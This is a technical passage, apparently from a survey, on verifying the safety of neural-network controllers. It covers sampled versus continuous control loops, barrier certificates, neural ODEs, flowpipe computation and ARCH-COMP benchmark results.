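to z, where the last two terms come from the rise and fall of the switch. The unwanted terms do not depend on T. So the flow first adds with T = 2 and then subtracts with T = 1. The difference is exactly v.

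Because a Lipschitz flow never merges two states, it cannot simply overwrite the old configuration. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that this is no real restriction, because a machine in which every configuration has at most one predecessor can carry out any computation. Store the current configuration of such a machine in three variables A (two for the tape and one for the machine's internal state), and let three more variables B start at zero. Each trip of the clock then performs four operations:

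1. Add the successor of A to B.
2. Subtract the predecessor of B from A, which leaves A at zero.
3. Add B to A.
4. Subtract A from B, which leaves B at zero.

With the base-4 encoding, a ReLU network can compute successors and predecessors exactly on valid tapes. A ninth variable stays at zero until the machine halts and then rises into the unsafe set. The whole vector field is a fixed ReLU network with rational weights, and the system enters the unsafe set if and only if the machine halts.

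If this argument is correct, continuous actuation does not make reachability decidable for exact real numbers, even for the plant x' = u. The construction is no more robust to noise than the version in rounds, since reading a digit still magnifies any error in the tape fourfold and nothing corrects the clock. It also needs more dimensions than some real closed loops have. The taxiing aircraft has two state variables and a controller without memory, so its trajectories lie in a plane and cannot cross. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, each trajectory that stays in a bounded region approaches either a set containing an equilibrium or a closed curve that it follows repeatedly.

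## What changes when a continuous controller is run in time steps

Between readings, a digital controller relies on old information about the state. A safety proof for either the continuous or the sampled loop therefore does not automatically hold for the other. It carries over if its safety margin is large enough to cover the error that sampling introduces. The margin needed depends on whether the loop amplifies or corrects that error.

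### The running example with a clock

The plant is x' = x + u and the controller is u = −clip(2x). Under zero-order hold the command keeps a constant value u₍k₎ after each reading x₍k₎, and s time units later the state is

x = eˢx₍k₎ + (eˢ − 1)u₍k₎.

If the reading is between −1/2 and 1/2, the command is −2x₍k₎, so the next reading, h time units later, is

x₍k+1₎ = (2 − eʰ)x₍k₎.

If the reading is above 1/2, the command is −1 and x₍k+1₎ = 1 − eʰ(1 − x₍k₎). The negative side is the mirror image. The hold time h determines what happens from initial set A (|x| ≤ 0.8):

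| Hold time h | Factor 2 − eʰ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0 to 1 | The state decays to zero |
| ln 2 to ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | −1 to 0 | The state overshoots zero each time but still decays |
| ln 3 to ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | −2 to −1 | The state usually never settles but stays between −1 and 1 |
| Above ln 4 | Below −2 | Some trajectories reach the unsafe set |

The worst starting state is 1/2, the smallest state that draws the full command of −1. One time step later, the state is 1 − eʰ/2, which is at least −1 exactly when h ≤ ln 4. Below −1, the plant's growth exceeds the controller's maximum command and the state diverges. For example, with h = 1.5, the state goes from 0.5 to −1.24 and then to −2.08, which is unsafe. The continuous loop brings the same starting state smoothly to zero.

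For h ≤ ln 4, every reading between −1 and 1 leads to another reading in that interval. The state moves in only one direction while the command is constant, so it cannot leave the interval and come back between readings. The loop is therefore safe when started in set A exactly when h ≤ ln 4, and the same holds for set B (|x| ≤ 1). The loop is also safe with an irregular clock if no round lasts longer than ln 4, because every such round keeps the state in the same interval.

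The time step would matter more with a stronger controller. Suppose u = −Kx with no limit on the command. The continuous loop converges to zero for every K above 1, but the sampled loop converges only if K is also below (eʰ + 1)/(eʰ − 1), which is about 20 for h = 0.1. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes the same problem for high-gain feedback in general, which succeeds in continuous time if the gain is large enough but can fail under sample-and-hold if the gain or the sampling time is too large.

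### Loops whose verdict changes with the clock

In the running example, reading the state often enough makes the loop safe. This is not true of every plant. Consider a frictionless cart with position p and speed v, whose controller sets the acceleration:

p' = v,  v' = u,  u = −p.

Two ReLU units can compute this command, which pulls the cart towards zero like a spring. Under continuous actuation, a cart that starts at rest at p = 1 swings between −1 and 1 forever, so it never reaches an unsafe set of |p| ≥ 2. Under zero-order hold, the force during each time step depends on the cart's position at the start of that step. This delay adds a little energy, and each step of length h enlarges the swing by a factor of about √(1 + h²/2). The swing doubles, taking the cart into the unsafe set, in roughly 2.8/h time units, which is 277 for h = 0.01. A shorter time step delays this but cannot prevent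 it.

The opposite can also happen. Give the cart a spring of its own and some negative friction, and let the controller push outwards:

p' = v,  v' = −2p + 0.1v + u,  u = p.

The continuous loop is unsafe because its swings grow by 5 per cent per time unit. With a time step of h = 1, the outward push arrives late and removes energy, so the swings shrink by about 19 per cent per round and the loop is safe from the same start. With h = 0.1, the delay is too short to absorb the energy, and the swings grow again. Shortening the step from 1 to 0.1 by installing a processor ten times faster would therefore make the loop unsafe, even if nothing else changed.

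Proofs can fail to transfer between continuous and discrete time in either direction, in both cases because they leave too little margin for the hold time used. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, remark that it is easy to construct control laws that satisfy a continuous-time barrier condition but violate the safety requirement when run in time steps. They also note that a controller designed with a discrete-time condition may violate the requirement between steps.

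### Violations between two readings

The car-following plant used by Teuber and colleagues shows how that happens. The gap p between two cars changes at rate v, and full braking changes v by 100 per second. Suppose the controller reads the state every half second instead of every tenth. At one reading the gap is 3 and v = −25, so the controller brakes fully. After t seconds the gap is

3 − 25t + 50t².

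At the next reading, t = 0.5, the gap is 3 again and the cars are moving apart. The gap is safe at both readings, but it reached zero at t = 0.2 and was negative until t = 0.3, so the cars had collided. The equation does not model the cars hitting each other, only their passing through, so a proof about the sequence of readings would not rule out the collision.

Some recent certificates cover the state only at the time steps. The theorem in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) guarantees that the state stays out of the unsafe set at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not between them.

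The same problem arises when a certificate comes from recorded data. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a network on finitely many trajectories and compares the certificate's values at successive recording times. Dividing their difference by the elapsed time gives only an average rate of change. In the car example, the gap's average rate over the half second is zero, although its actual rate ranges from −25 to 25. The paper bounds the difference between the recorded average and the highest actual rate, so a sufficiently negative average guarantees a negative rate throughout the interval.

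For a controller, one can require a safety margin at each reading. Let s(x) be a function that is at least zero on safe states, let G bound its slope, and let M bound the speed of the state. Within a round of length h, s can change by at most GMh. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) use this in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* to prove that if s is at least GMh at the end of a round, it was never negative during the round. The gap in the car example changes by at most 25 per second, so a gap of 12.5 at the second reading would rule out a collision. This margin is cautious, since 3.125 would have been enough in that manoeuvre. With readings every tenth of a second, the required margin falls to 2.5.

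The controller predicts s at the next reading for each possible command and picks a command that keeps the prediction high enough. A condition on the gap's current rate of change could not be used to choose between commands, because the brakes affect the acceleration and the command has no immediate influence on v. The command does affect the gap half a second later, so a prediction can be used to compare commands.

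### How fast the two loops can drift apart

A more general way to transfer a proof is to treat whatever the clock or the processor adds as a disturbance. Let x follow the ideal loop x' = F(x) and let y follow the real one, y' = F(y) + d, where d is never larger than ε. Both start from the same state. If L is a Lipschitz constant of F, the distance r between them grows no faster than

r' ≤ Lr + ε.

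Multiplying by e^(−Lt) turns this into a bound on the rate of change of re^(−Lt), which can be at most εe^(−Lt). Integrating from 0 to T and multiplying back gives the same bound as for the approximating networks:

r(T) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

If every ideal trajectory stays further from the unsafe set than the bound on the distance between the ideal and real trajectories up to time T, the real loop is safe up to T. The bound is symmetric, so a proof for the real loop also carries over to the ideal one in the same way, provided the proof covers the time between readings.

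In the running example L = 1, because the closed loop's right-hand side has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.022 at T = 10 and 485 at T = 20. The second value is useless because the unsafe region begins at 2. The bound cannot be improved in general, since a constant disturbance at the unstable equilibrium x = 1 produces exactly this growth.

Sampling error can be handled the same way. While |x| < 2, the state moves at a speed of at most 3, so it is at most 3h from the last reading. The command changes twice as fast as the state, so the command's error is at most 6h. Ideal trajectories from set A never go beyond 0.8, so they stay at least 1.2 from the unsafe set. With h = 0.001, the bound guarantees that the sampled loop is safe until T = 5.3. Sampling a thousand times faster would extend T by only 6.9 time units, because T grows with the logarithm of 1/h.

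Rounding has a similar effect at the edge of set B. A 64-bit number near 1 carries a rounding error of up to about 2⁻⁵³. If the state starts this far above 1, the error grows to 1 after 53 ln 2 ≈ 36.7 time units, and the state reaches the unsafe set. Each further binary digit of precision delays this by 0.69 time units, so an hour of safe operation, with time in seconds, would take about 5,200 digits. A faster clock does not help, because the command is already at its maximum. A simulation in 64-bit arithmetic may not reveal the problem, because if it starts from exactly 1, it calculates x' = 0 and the state stays there.

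Rounding is harmless when the system starts in set A. In the middle region, the loop shrinks earlier errors in every round, and for h up to ln 2, a persistent command error of size e moves the state by at most e in the long run. This result does not follow from the exponential bound, which is based on the largest slope anywhere and on the assumption that every error grows.

### Regions that push back

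A proof based on an invariant region avoids the exponential, because the loop only has to correct errors at the region's edge. At the edge of the region |x| ≤ 0.9 from the earlier barrier certificate, the continuous loop moves inwards at a speed of 0.1. Inside the region the state's speed is at most 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so holding the command for h time units causes an error of at most 2 · 1.9h = 3.8h. If this error is less than 0.1, the sampled loop still moves inwards at the edge, so every h below about 0.026 is safe for unlimited time.

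This guarantee is sound but very cautious. The sampled loop stays within |x| ≤ 0.9 for every h up to ln 3.8 ≈ 1.335, about 50 times the guaranteed hold time. The estimate assumes that a stale reading always changes the command, but the command is −1 for every reading above 1/2. At 0.9, a stale reading can therefore give the wrong command only if it was taken below 1/2, and at a speed of at most 1.9 the state needs at least 0.21 time units to get from 1/2 to 0.9. Including this in the estimate raises the guaranteed hold time from 0.026 to 0.21.

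Breeden and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared ways of bounding the same error for a wheeled robot driving around an obstacle of radius 10. An earlier method bounds the robot's movement between readings with an exponential formula like the one above. They replaced this formula with speed multiplied by time, then developed a condition that uses the second derivative of the barrier function. The table shows how far each method shrinks the safe set at best, measured by the value of the barrier function, which is roughly a distance here.

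| Time between readings | Exponential bound | Speed × time | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The columns use the same robot and time steps and differ only in the mathematics. At a time step of 0.1, that difference determines whether the robot is allowed to approach the obstacle at all. In another simulation, the robot had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, and only the controllers using the second-derivative condition got through.

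*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) gives conditions under which fast sampling keeps any safety violation small, as engineers often assume it does. Under these conditions, for any slight enlargement of the safe set, some sampling time keeps the state inside the enlarged set. The continuous controller must push trajectories back once they have left the original set. The frictionless cart does not meet this requirement, because a spring without friction does not push them back. Even when the theorem applies, the state may leave the original set. In the paper's simulation of adaptive cruise control, a car that started on the edge of the safe set left it at every sampling frequency shown.

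The command can include an extra term that pushes the system towards the inside of the safe set, to stop it from leaving between readings. With fast enough sampling, the adjusted controller keeps the original set invariant. But the required sampling time depends on several constants that are difficult to find in practice. An alternative is a controller without a fixed clock, which takes a new reading whenever the barrier condition is about to fail.

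Real sensors and clocks are also imperfect. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, extend the barrier approach to bounded disturbances and measurement errors. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) allows the time between readings to vary between two limits, but it proves stability, not safety.

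Another option is to include the clock in the model from the start, which avoids having to transfer a proof. Teuber and colleagues' envelope for the cruise controller does this. So does *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), which uses a timer that lets the controller choose a new command from the envelope once per sampling period.

### Verifying the continuous loop directly

For the taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that existing verification methods get worse as the time steps get shorter. They divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells and calculated which starting cells guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway.

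| Controller | Share of cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 reading per second | 90% |
| 2 readings per second | 89% |
| 10 readings per second | 76% |
| 100 readings per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

The fall to zero at 100 readings per second comes from the grid, not from the aircraft becoming more dangerous. After each round, the method enlarges the set of reachable states to whole cells. The state space is at least 20 metres wide, so each cell is at least 0.16 metres wide. If the aircraft drifts one centimetre across a cell border, the method has to allow for every position in the new cell. A path through the grid can therefore advance by a whole cell per round. That is a sideways speed of 0.16 metres per second with one reading per second, but 16 metres per second with 100 readings, although the aircraft taxis at only 5 metres per second.

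*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces this error by joining several rounds into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. Its method also keeps track of which command belongs to which state, whereas the older method combined the worst state in a cell with the worst command. On the taxiing system, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175 per cent larger. However, each added round makes the network to be analysed bigger. At 100 readings per second, joining one second's rounds would take 100 copies of the image generator, the controller and the aircraft's equations.

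The continuous method avoids the rounds. For each cell, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues simulate some trajectories, draw a slightly larger region around them and fit a linear formula to the network's commands there. They add an error band wide enough to cover the difference between the formula and the network. A standard tool for differential equations then encloses all the states that the aircraft can reach during one time step. If the enclosure leaves the region where the formula is valid, they enlarge the region and start again. The method rounds to cells only once per time step, so the error no longer grows with how often a real controller would act.

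The 84 per cent is not yet fully proved, because it depends on the error bands containing the network's output. Two leading network verifiers could not settle this for about 80 per cent of the cells, even though one verifier had a time limit of 12 hours. They confirmed most of the remaining cells and found a few where the network exceeded its band by around 5 per cent. The last row of the table shows the result with all the bands widened by 10 per cent, but the verifiers' results were similar.

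A complete proof would apply to a continuous controller, which no computer can run. But a designer could extend it to a digital controller by widening the error band to include the error from holding the command. At 100 readings per second, the aircraft travels only 5 centimetres between readings, so the extra width may be small. The continuous model could then help to certify a fast digital controller for which the grid method verifies nothing.

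### Neural ODEs and residual networks

A controller whose memory evolves continuously has a second source of time steps, the numerical solver that its neural ODE needs. Euler's method turns the neural ODE into a residual network, in which each block adds a correction f(x) to its input x.

An Euler step is not the same as a zero-order hold. In the middle region of the running example, the continuous loop is x' = −x, and one step of length h multiplies the state by a different factor in each case:

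| Step h | Continuous loop | Euler's method | Zero-order hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.351 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.718 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | −0.500 | −2.482 |

With h = 1.5, the state still decays under Euler's method, but the sampled controller drives it away from zero. Euler's method holds both the plant's growth rate and the command fixed during each step, whereas zero-order hold fixes only the command while the plant keeps growing. A proof about the Euler version therefore applies to the solver inside a controller, but not to the controller's interaction with a plant that changes between updates.

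In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) calculate how far a neural ODE's output can be from that of a residual network with one block. By Taylor's theorem, the difference after one time unit has the form ½f'(x)f(x), where x is some state that the neural ODE passes through. They bound this expression over a set containing all such states and add the result to the output set of either model. If the enlarged set is safe, the other model is safe too. Their formula assumes that all coordinates share the same intermediate state, which is not true in general, but the box they use is still valid because it bounds each coordinate separately.

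On a five-dimensional test system, the box bounded the difference by 0.064 in every coordinate, while a bound with the factor (e^L − 1)/L, where L = 3.62, gave 0.64. Only the smaller bound was tight enough to prove each model safe from an analysis of the other. However, the first step already encloses every state that the neural ODE visits, which is a large part of verifying it directly. The theory also assumes a smooth f, although Sayed and colleagues expect that it can be extended to ReLU networks.

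The difference between a residual network and its corresponding neural ODE need not disappear as the network gains blocks. Sander, Ablin and Peyre (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, prove that their bound on this difference is tight and does not tend to zero unless the blocks change smoothly from one to the next. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) shows that if the weights vary smoothly, the difference is at most proportional to one over the number of blocks. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) likewise gives an error proportional to the step size.

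These results suit image classification, because the neural ODE then runs for a fixed time and stops. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that researchers have barely studied the safety of neural ODEs, and makes such links between continuous and discrete models a goal of his doctoral research. In a controller, the solver's error at the end of one time unit becomes part of the starting state for the next. Over a long run, these errors compound exponentially in the worst case, unless the loop corrects them, as it does in the running example when it starts from set A.

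## Whether bounded verification problems can be solved at useful size

A time limit and a small tolerance make safety decidable for a very wide class of closed loops, but the computation may still take too long to be useful. Current tools can verify some learned controllers for plants with 12 state variables over a few seconds, yet they fail on others with only four.

### Computable at a price

A simple algorithm encloses every state a Lipschitz closed loop can reach up to time T. If L is the Lipschitz constant, two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most re^(LT) apart at time T. The algorithm cuts the initial set into small boxes, simulates the trajectory from the centre of each box with a guaranteed error bound, and adds a margin around it to cover trajectories from the rest of the box. Smaller boxes need smaller margins, so the enclosure can be as accurate as the user likes.

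The number of boxes is the problem. In the running example, where L = 1, covering the initial set A (|x| ≤ 0.8) requires about 11,900 boxes, each about 0.00013 wide, for T = 5 and an accuracy of 0.01. Six such state variables would require about 3 × 10²⁴ boxes, and each further time unit would multiply that number by about 400.

A cleverer algorithm can often do much better, but not always. In 2010 Akitoshi Kawamura answered a question Ker-I Ko had raised in 1983 about equations of the form y' = g(t, y) with y(0) = 0. He constructed a function g that is Lipschitz in y and computable in polynomial time, but for which finding the solution up to t = 1 is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because Euler's method stores only the current state, though it may need around 2ⁿ steps to get n binary digits right. For Kawamura's equation, no algorithm can find the solution in polynomial time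 unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

This theorem is weaker evidence about controllers than it may seem, because the difficulty grows with the number of digits required, and an engineer needs only a few. Kawamura's g also encodes harder and harder problems in ever shorter intervals of time, whereas a ReLU network has only finitely many affine regions. If g is analytic, as it is when a tanh network continuously controls an analytic plant, computing the solution from a single starting state takes only polynomial time in the number of digits. The hardness results of Bournez and colleagues are more relevant, because their networks grow with the problem and the verifier must cover a whole box of inputs.

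### A flowpipe, step by step

A flowpipe is a computed set that encloses every state reachable up to a given time. For a controller with a zero-order hold, the usual computation repeats four steps:

1. Take a set that contains every possible state at the current reading.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue for states in this set.
3. Enclose all the states that the plant can visit during the next control period, and check that none is unsafe.
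4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next round.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the running example, let the controller read the state every 0.1 time units, and let the initial set be the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. The command is −2x, so it lies between −0.8 and −0.4. After one period the state is 1.105x + 0.105u. Combining the smallest x with the strongest command gives a lower bound of 0.137, and combining the largest x with the weakest command gives an upper bound of 0.4. The true states lie between 0.179 and 0.358, so the computed interval is too wide after just one period.

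| Rounds | Computed interval | True interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.22 to 0.57 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| 10 | −1.01 to 1.45 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 13 | −1.72 to 2.31 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

In round 13 the enclosure reaches the unsafe set at x = 2, so the verifier must return "unknown", although every real trajectory is close to zero by then. The error arises because the second step discards the connection between the state and the command, which allows the calculation to combine x = 0.4 with the weak command that the network would issue only at x = 0.2.

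Better methods keep track of how the command depends on the state. If the state is x = 0.3 + 0.1s, where s is any number between −1 and 1, then the command is −0.6 − 0.2s and the next state is 0.268 + 0.089s. This gives the true interval, up to rounding. A Taylor model generalises this idea by using a polynomial in symbols such as s and the time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

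For the third step, the tool needs a polynomial for the plant's motion and a proof that the error interval is large enough. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the standard method, Picard iteration. It repeatedly substitutes an approximate solution into the integral form of the differential equation. Two substitutions in the example give

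x₀ + (x₀ + u)(τ + τ²/2),

where x₀ is the state at the reading and τ is the time since then. Now guess that this is wrong by at most 0.0001, and substitute the polynomial with that error once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.000077. Because the new error fits inside the guessed one, the true solution must lie within the guess. If it did not fit, the tool would enlarge the guess and try again. The enclosure covers the whole control period, so it also catches dangerous excursions between readings.

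Bends in the network cause errors that a Taylor model cannot remove. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The function clip(2x) bends at 0.5, so no linear formula matches it exactly on this interval, but x + 0.45 is within 0.05 of it everywhere. This causes an error of only 0.005 in the next state, but the error carries over into later rounds, which add more. Splitting the interval at 0.5 would remove this error. With n state variables, however, halving a box along every axis produces 2ⁿ pieces, and each needs its own flowpipe.

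### Turning a sigmoid into a differential equation

Verisig, the 2018 tool by Ivanov and colleagues, avoids a separate method for bounding the network. It uses the fact that a sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. For a fixed input z, let g(s) be the sigmoid of zs. Then

g' = z·g·(1 − g),  g(0) = 1/2,

and g(1) is the sigmoid of z. For z = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881 as s goes from 0 to 1.

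Verisig turns each layer of the network into a mode of a hybrid automaton. The plant's state stays fixed while the layer's units follow their differential equations for one unit of artificial time. A jump then computes the weighted sums for the next layer. The whole closed loop becomes a hybrid automaton that Flow*, an existing flowpipe tool, can analyse. The method also covers tanh units, using a similar equation, but not ReLU units. Each layer adds a stretch of flowpipe in every round, so a network with three hidden layers adds 150 stretches over 50 rounds.

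Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on a car that must climb out of a valley and on a quadrotor. Verisig was also entered in earlier editions of the competition that now gives the best overview of the field. CROWN-Reach, a current entrant, still uses Flow* for the plant but bounds the network directly with linear functions of its input.

### What current tools can verify

The competition is part of ARCH, an annual workshop. Its organisers run all the tools on the same server and aim to describe what the tools can do, not to rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table covers eight problems from seven of these benchmarks, and includes only the three tools that model the zero-order hold. A time in the table means that the tool proved the required property.

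| Problem | State variables | Hidden units | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 rounds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s, 10 rounds | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 rounds | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 rounds | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
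| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 rounds | 33 s | 58 min | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 rounds | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 rounds | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 rounds | unknown | no result | unknown |

None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Within that range, network size predicts difficulty poorly. All three tools verified the unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons, in about ten seconds or less, but none verified the docking controller, which has 512. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the safety requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear function of its distance from the target. CORA's enclosure also grew explosively on docking, although the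 simulated trajectories looked stable.

Another hard benchmark requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart. The controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 updates. CORA verified it only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 per cent of its volume. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after shrinking the initial set to one hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of its volume.

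Showing that a system is unsafe is much easier than proving that it is safe. An airplane model with 12 state variables violates its requirement when starting from one corner of the initial set, and all three tools confirmed this within seven seconds.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, so its results apply to a different closed loop from the one the other three tools analyze. It verified the cruise controller in 0.12 seconds. For the trained controller of a single pendulum, the verdict depends on how often the controller acts. The other three tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement with a control period of 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a starting state from which it misses the requirement under continuous actuation.

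Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2024 and reported only one additional verified problem. In 2026 the verdicts of the four returning tools were essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in speed, as JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Other ways to reach larger systems

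TNODEV, the neural ODE verifier of Sayed and colleagues, computes many loose enclosures rather than a few tight ones. It encloses the reachable states in a box and tracks the box's lower and upper corners with a system that has twice as many variables as the original. On a two-dimensional spiral, this method was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA, but its box was about four times wider than their enclosures. TNODEV compensates by splitting the initial set and computing a box for each part.

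TNODEV's rule for choosing which axis to split greatly affects the number of pieces and the running time. On a neural ODE with 12 state variables, always splitting the widest side took 1,019 pieces and 2.7 minutes. A rule that also considers how strongly each variable affects the rates of change took 32 pieces and 56 seconds. A third rule, which estimates each variable's effect by computing extra enclosures, reached its limit of 5,000 iterations after 54 minutes without verifying any piece. Across six problems and three rules, TNODEV returned "safe" in 14 of 18 runs and "unknown" in the other four, all with the third rule. The problems included a cruise-control loop with eight state variables, which took 2.7 minutes with a linear plant model and 20 minutes with a nonlinear one.

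Verification can handle far more variables when the dynamics are linear. Sayed and colleagues also tested image classifiers containing a linear neural ODE, the larger of which had 1,690 state variables, without using splitting. TNODEV certified 30 of 50 images at 0.8 seconds each, while NNV 2.0 certified all 50 at 166 seconds each. NNV 2.0 can represent the reachable set of a linear system exactly, unlike TNODEV, which uses boxes. These classifiers also have no control loop to feed errors back.

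Shen and Chou instead simplify the Taylor model so that graphics processors can handle many flowpipes in parallel. A full degree-three polynomial in 12 state variables and time has 560 coefficients per state variable, and the number rises steeply with the dimension. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps the linear terms and at most a restricted set of quadratic ones, so the total number of coefficients grows only with the square of the dimension. They report experiments on quadrotors and object-pushing robots, with systems of up to 72 dimensions.

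DiffReach is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the size of the enclosure. Shen and Chou use this during training to penalise networks with large enclosures. The 72 dimensions are therefore not directly comparable with the competition's 12, because the competition gave the tools fixed networks to verify. When the plant model is itself a network trained on data, the guarantee covers only that model, and the real object may behave differently.

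Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that give one fixed command per box of the state space, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network. For cruise control, they repaired five controllers and verified them for unlimited time, from initial sets covering about 96 per cent of the safe states considered. Repair and verification took about 2 seconds on average when the algorithm was given in advance the states that make a crash unavoidable. With the same information, retraining a ReLU network until it passed an existing verifier took about 29 minutes.

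On a smaller initial set, repair took an average of 163 seconds when the algorithm never recorded which states were already lost, 29 seconds when it recorded them as it ran, and 3 seconds when it was given them all beforehand.

Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for the spacecraft docking plant up to the point of docking. The controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation needed changes in 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total. This suggests that the plant itself is not what makes the tools fail, although it does not solve the competition's benchmark, which specifies a particular tanh network.

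### Whether the difficulty is intrinsic

The worst-case theorems suggest that the tools fail because the problem is hard. Bounded verification is NP-complete even with a tolerance, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm is fast on every network. The slow progress in the competition is consistent with this. But the hardness proofs use hand-built networks, and trained controllers may be much easier.

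The robot navigation benchmark tests more directly whether the controller affects how hard verification is. Its two networks have the same architecture, plant and task. One was trained normally on single states, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it less sensitive to small uncertainties in the state. CORA verified the robustly trained network about 180 times faster than the standard one, CROWN-Reach verified it about six times faster, and JuliaReach verified only the robustly trained network. Both networks have the same worst-case complexity, so it cannot explain the difference. But this is only one pair of networks, and robust training is designed to produce controllers that are easier to verify, so the result does not show that ordinary training also produces such controllers.

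Differences between tools also suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the methods. CORA needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. In another repair experiment, a simulated car behaved safely in all 1,000 test runs, but verification failed after three time steps. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the controller was unsafe in rare cases or the enclosure was too loose. Changing the command in 39 boxes was enough to obtain a proof, and the whole repair took 42 seconds.

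The number of state variables seems harder to overcome than the size of the network. The invariance tests by Jouret and colleagues and the certificate search by Kong and colleagues both slowed sharply as the number of state variables grew. These results come from a few plants and methods, but they are consistent with a simple count in which the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Methods that keep their enclosures tight without splitting can avoid this growth, and the 72-dimensional experiments suggest that training can help them do so.

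The competition has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, and all of their networks are small, so its results cannot yet show how large a problem can be verified. A better test would measure how verification time grows with controller size and plant dimension, using controllers produced with and without robust training.
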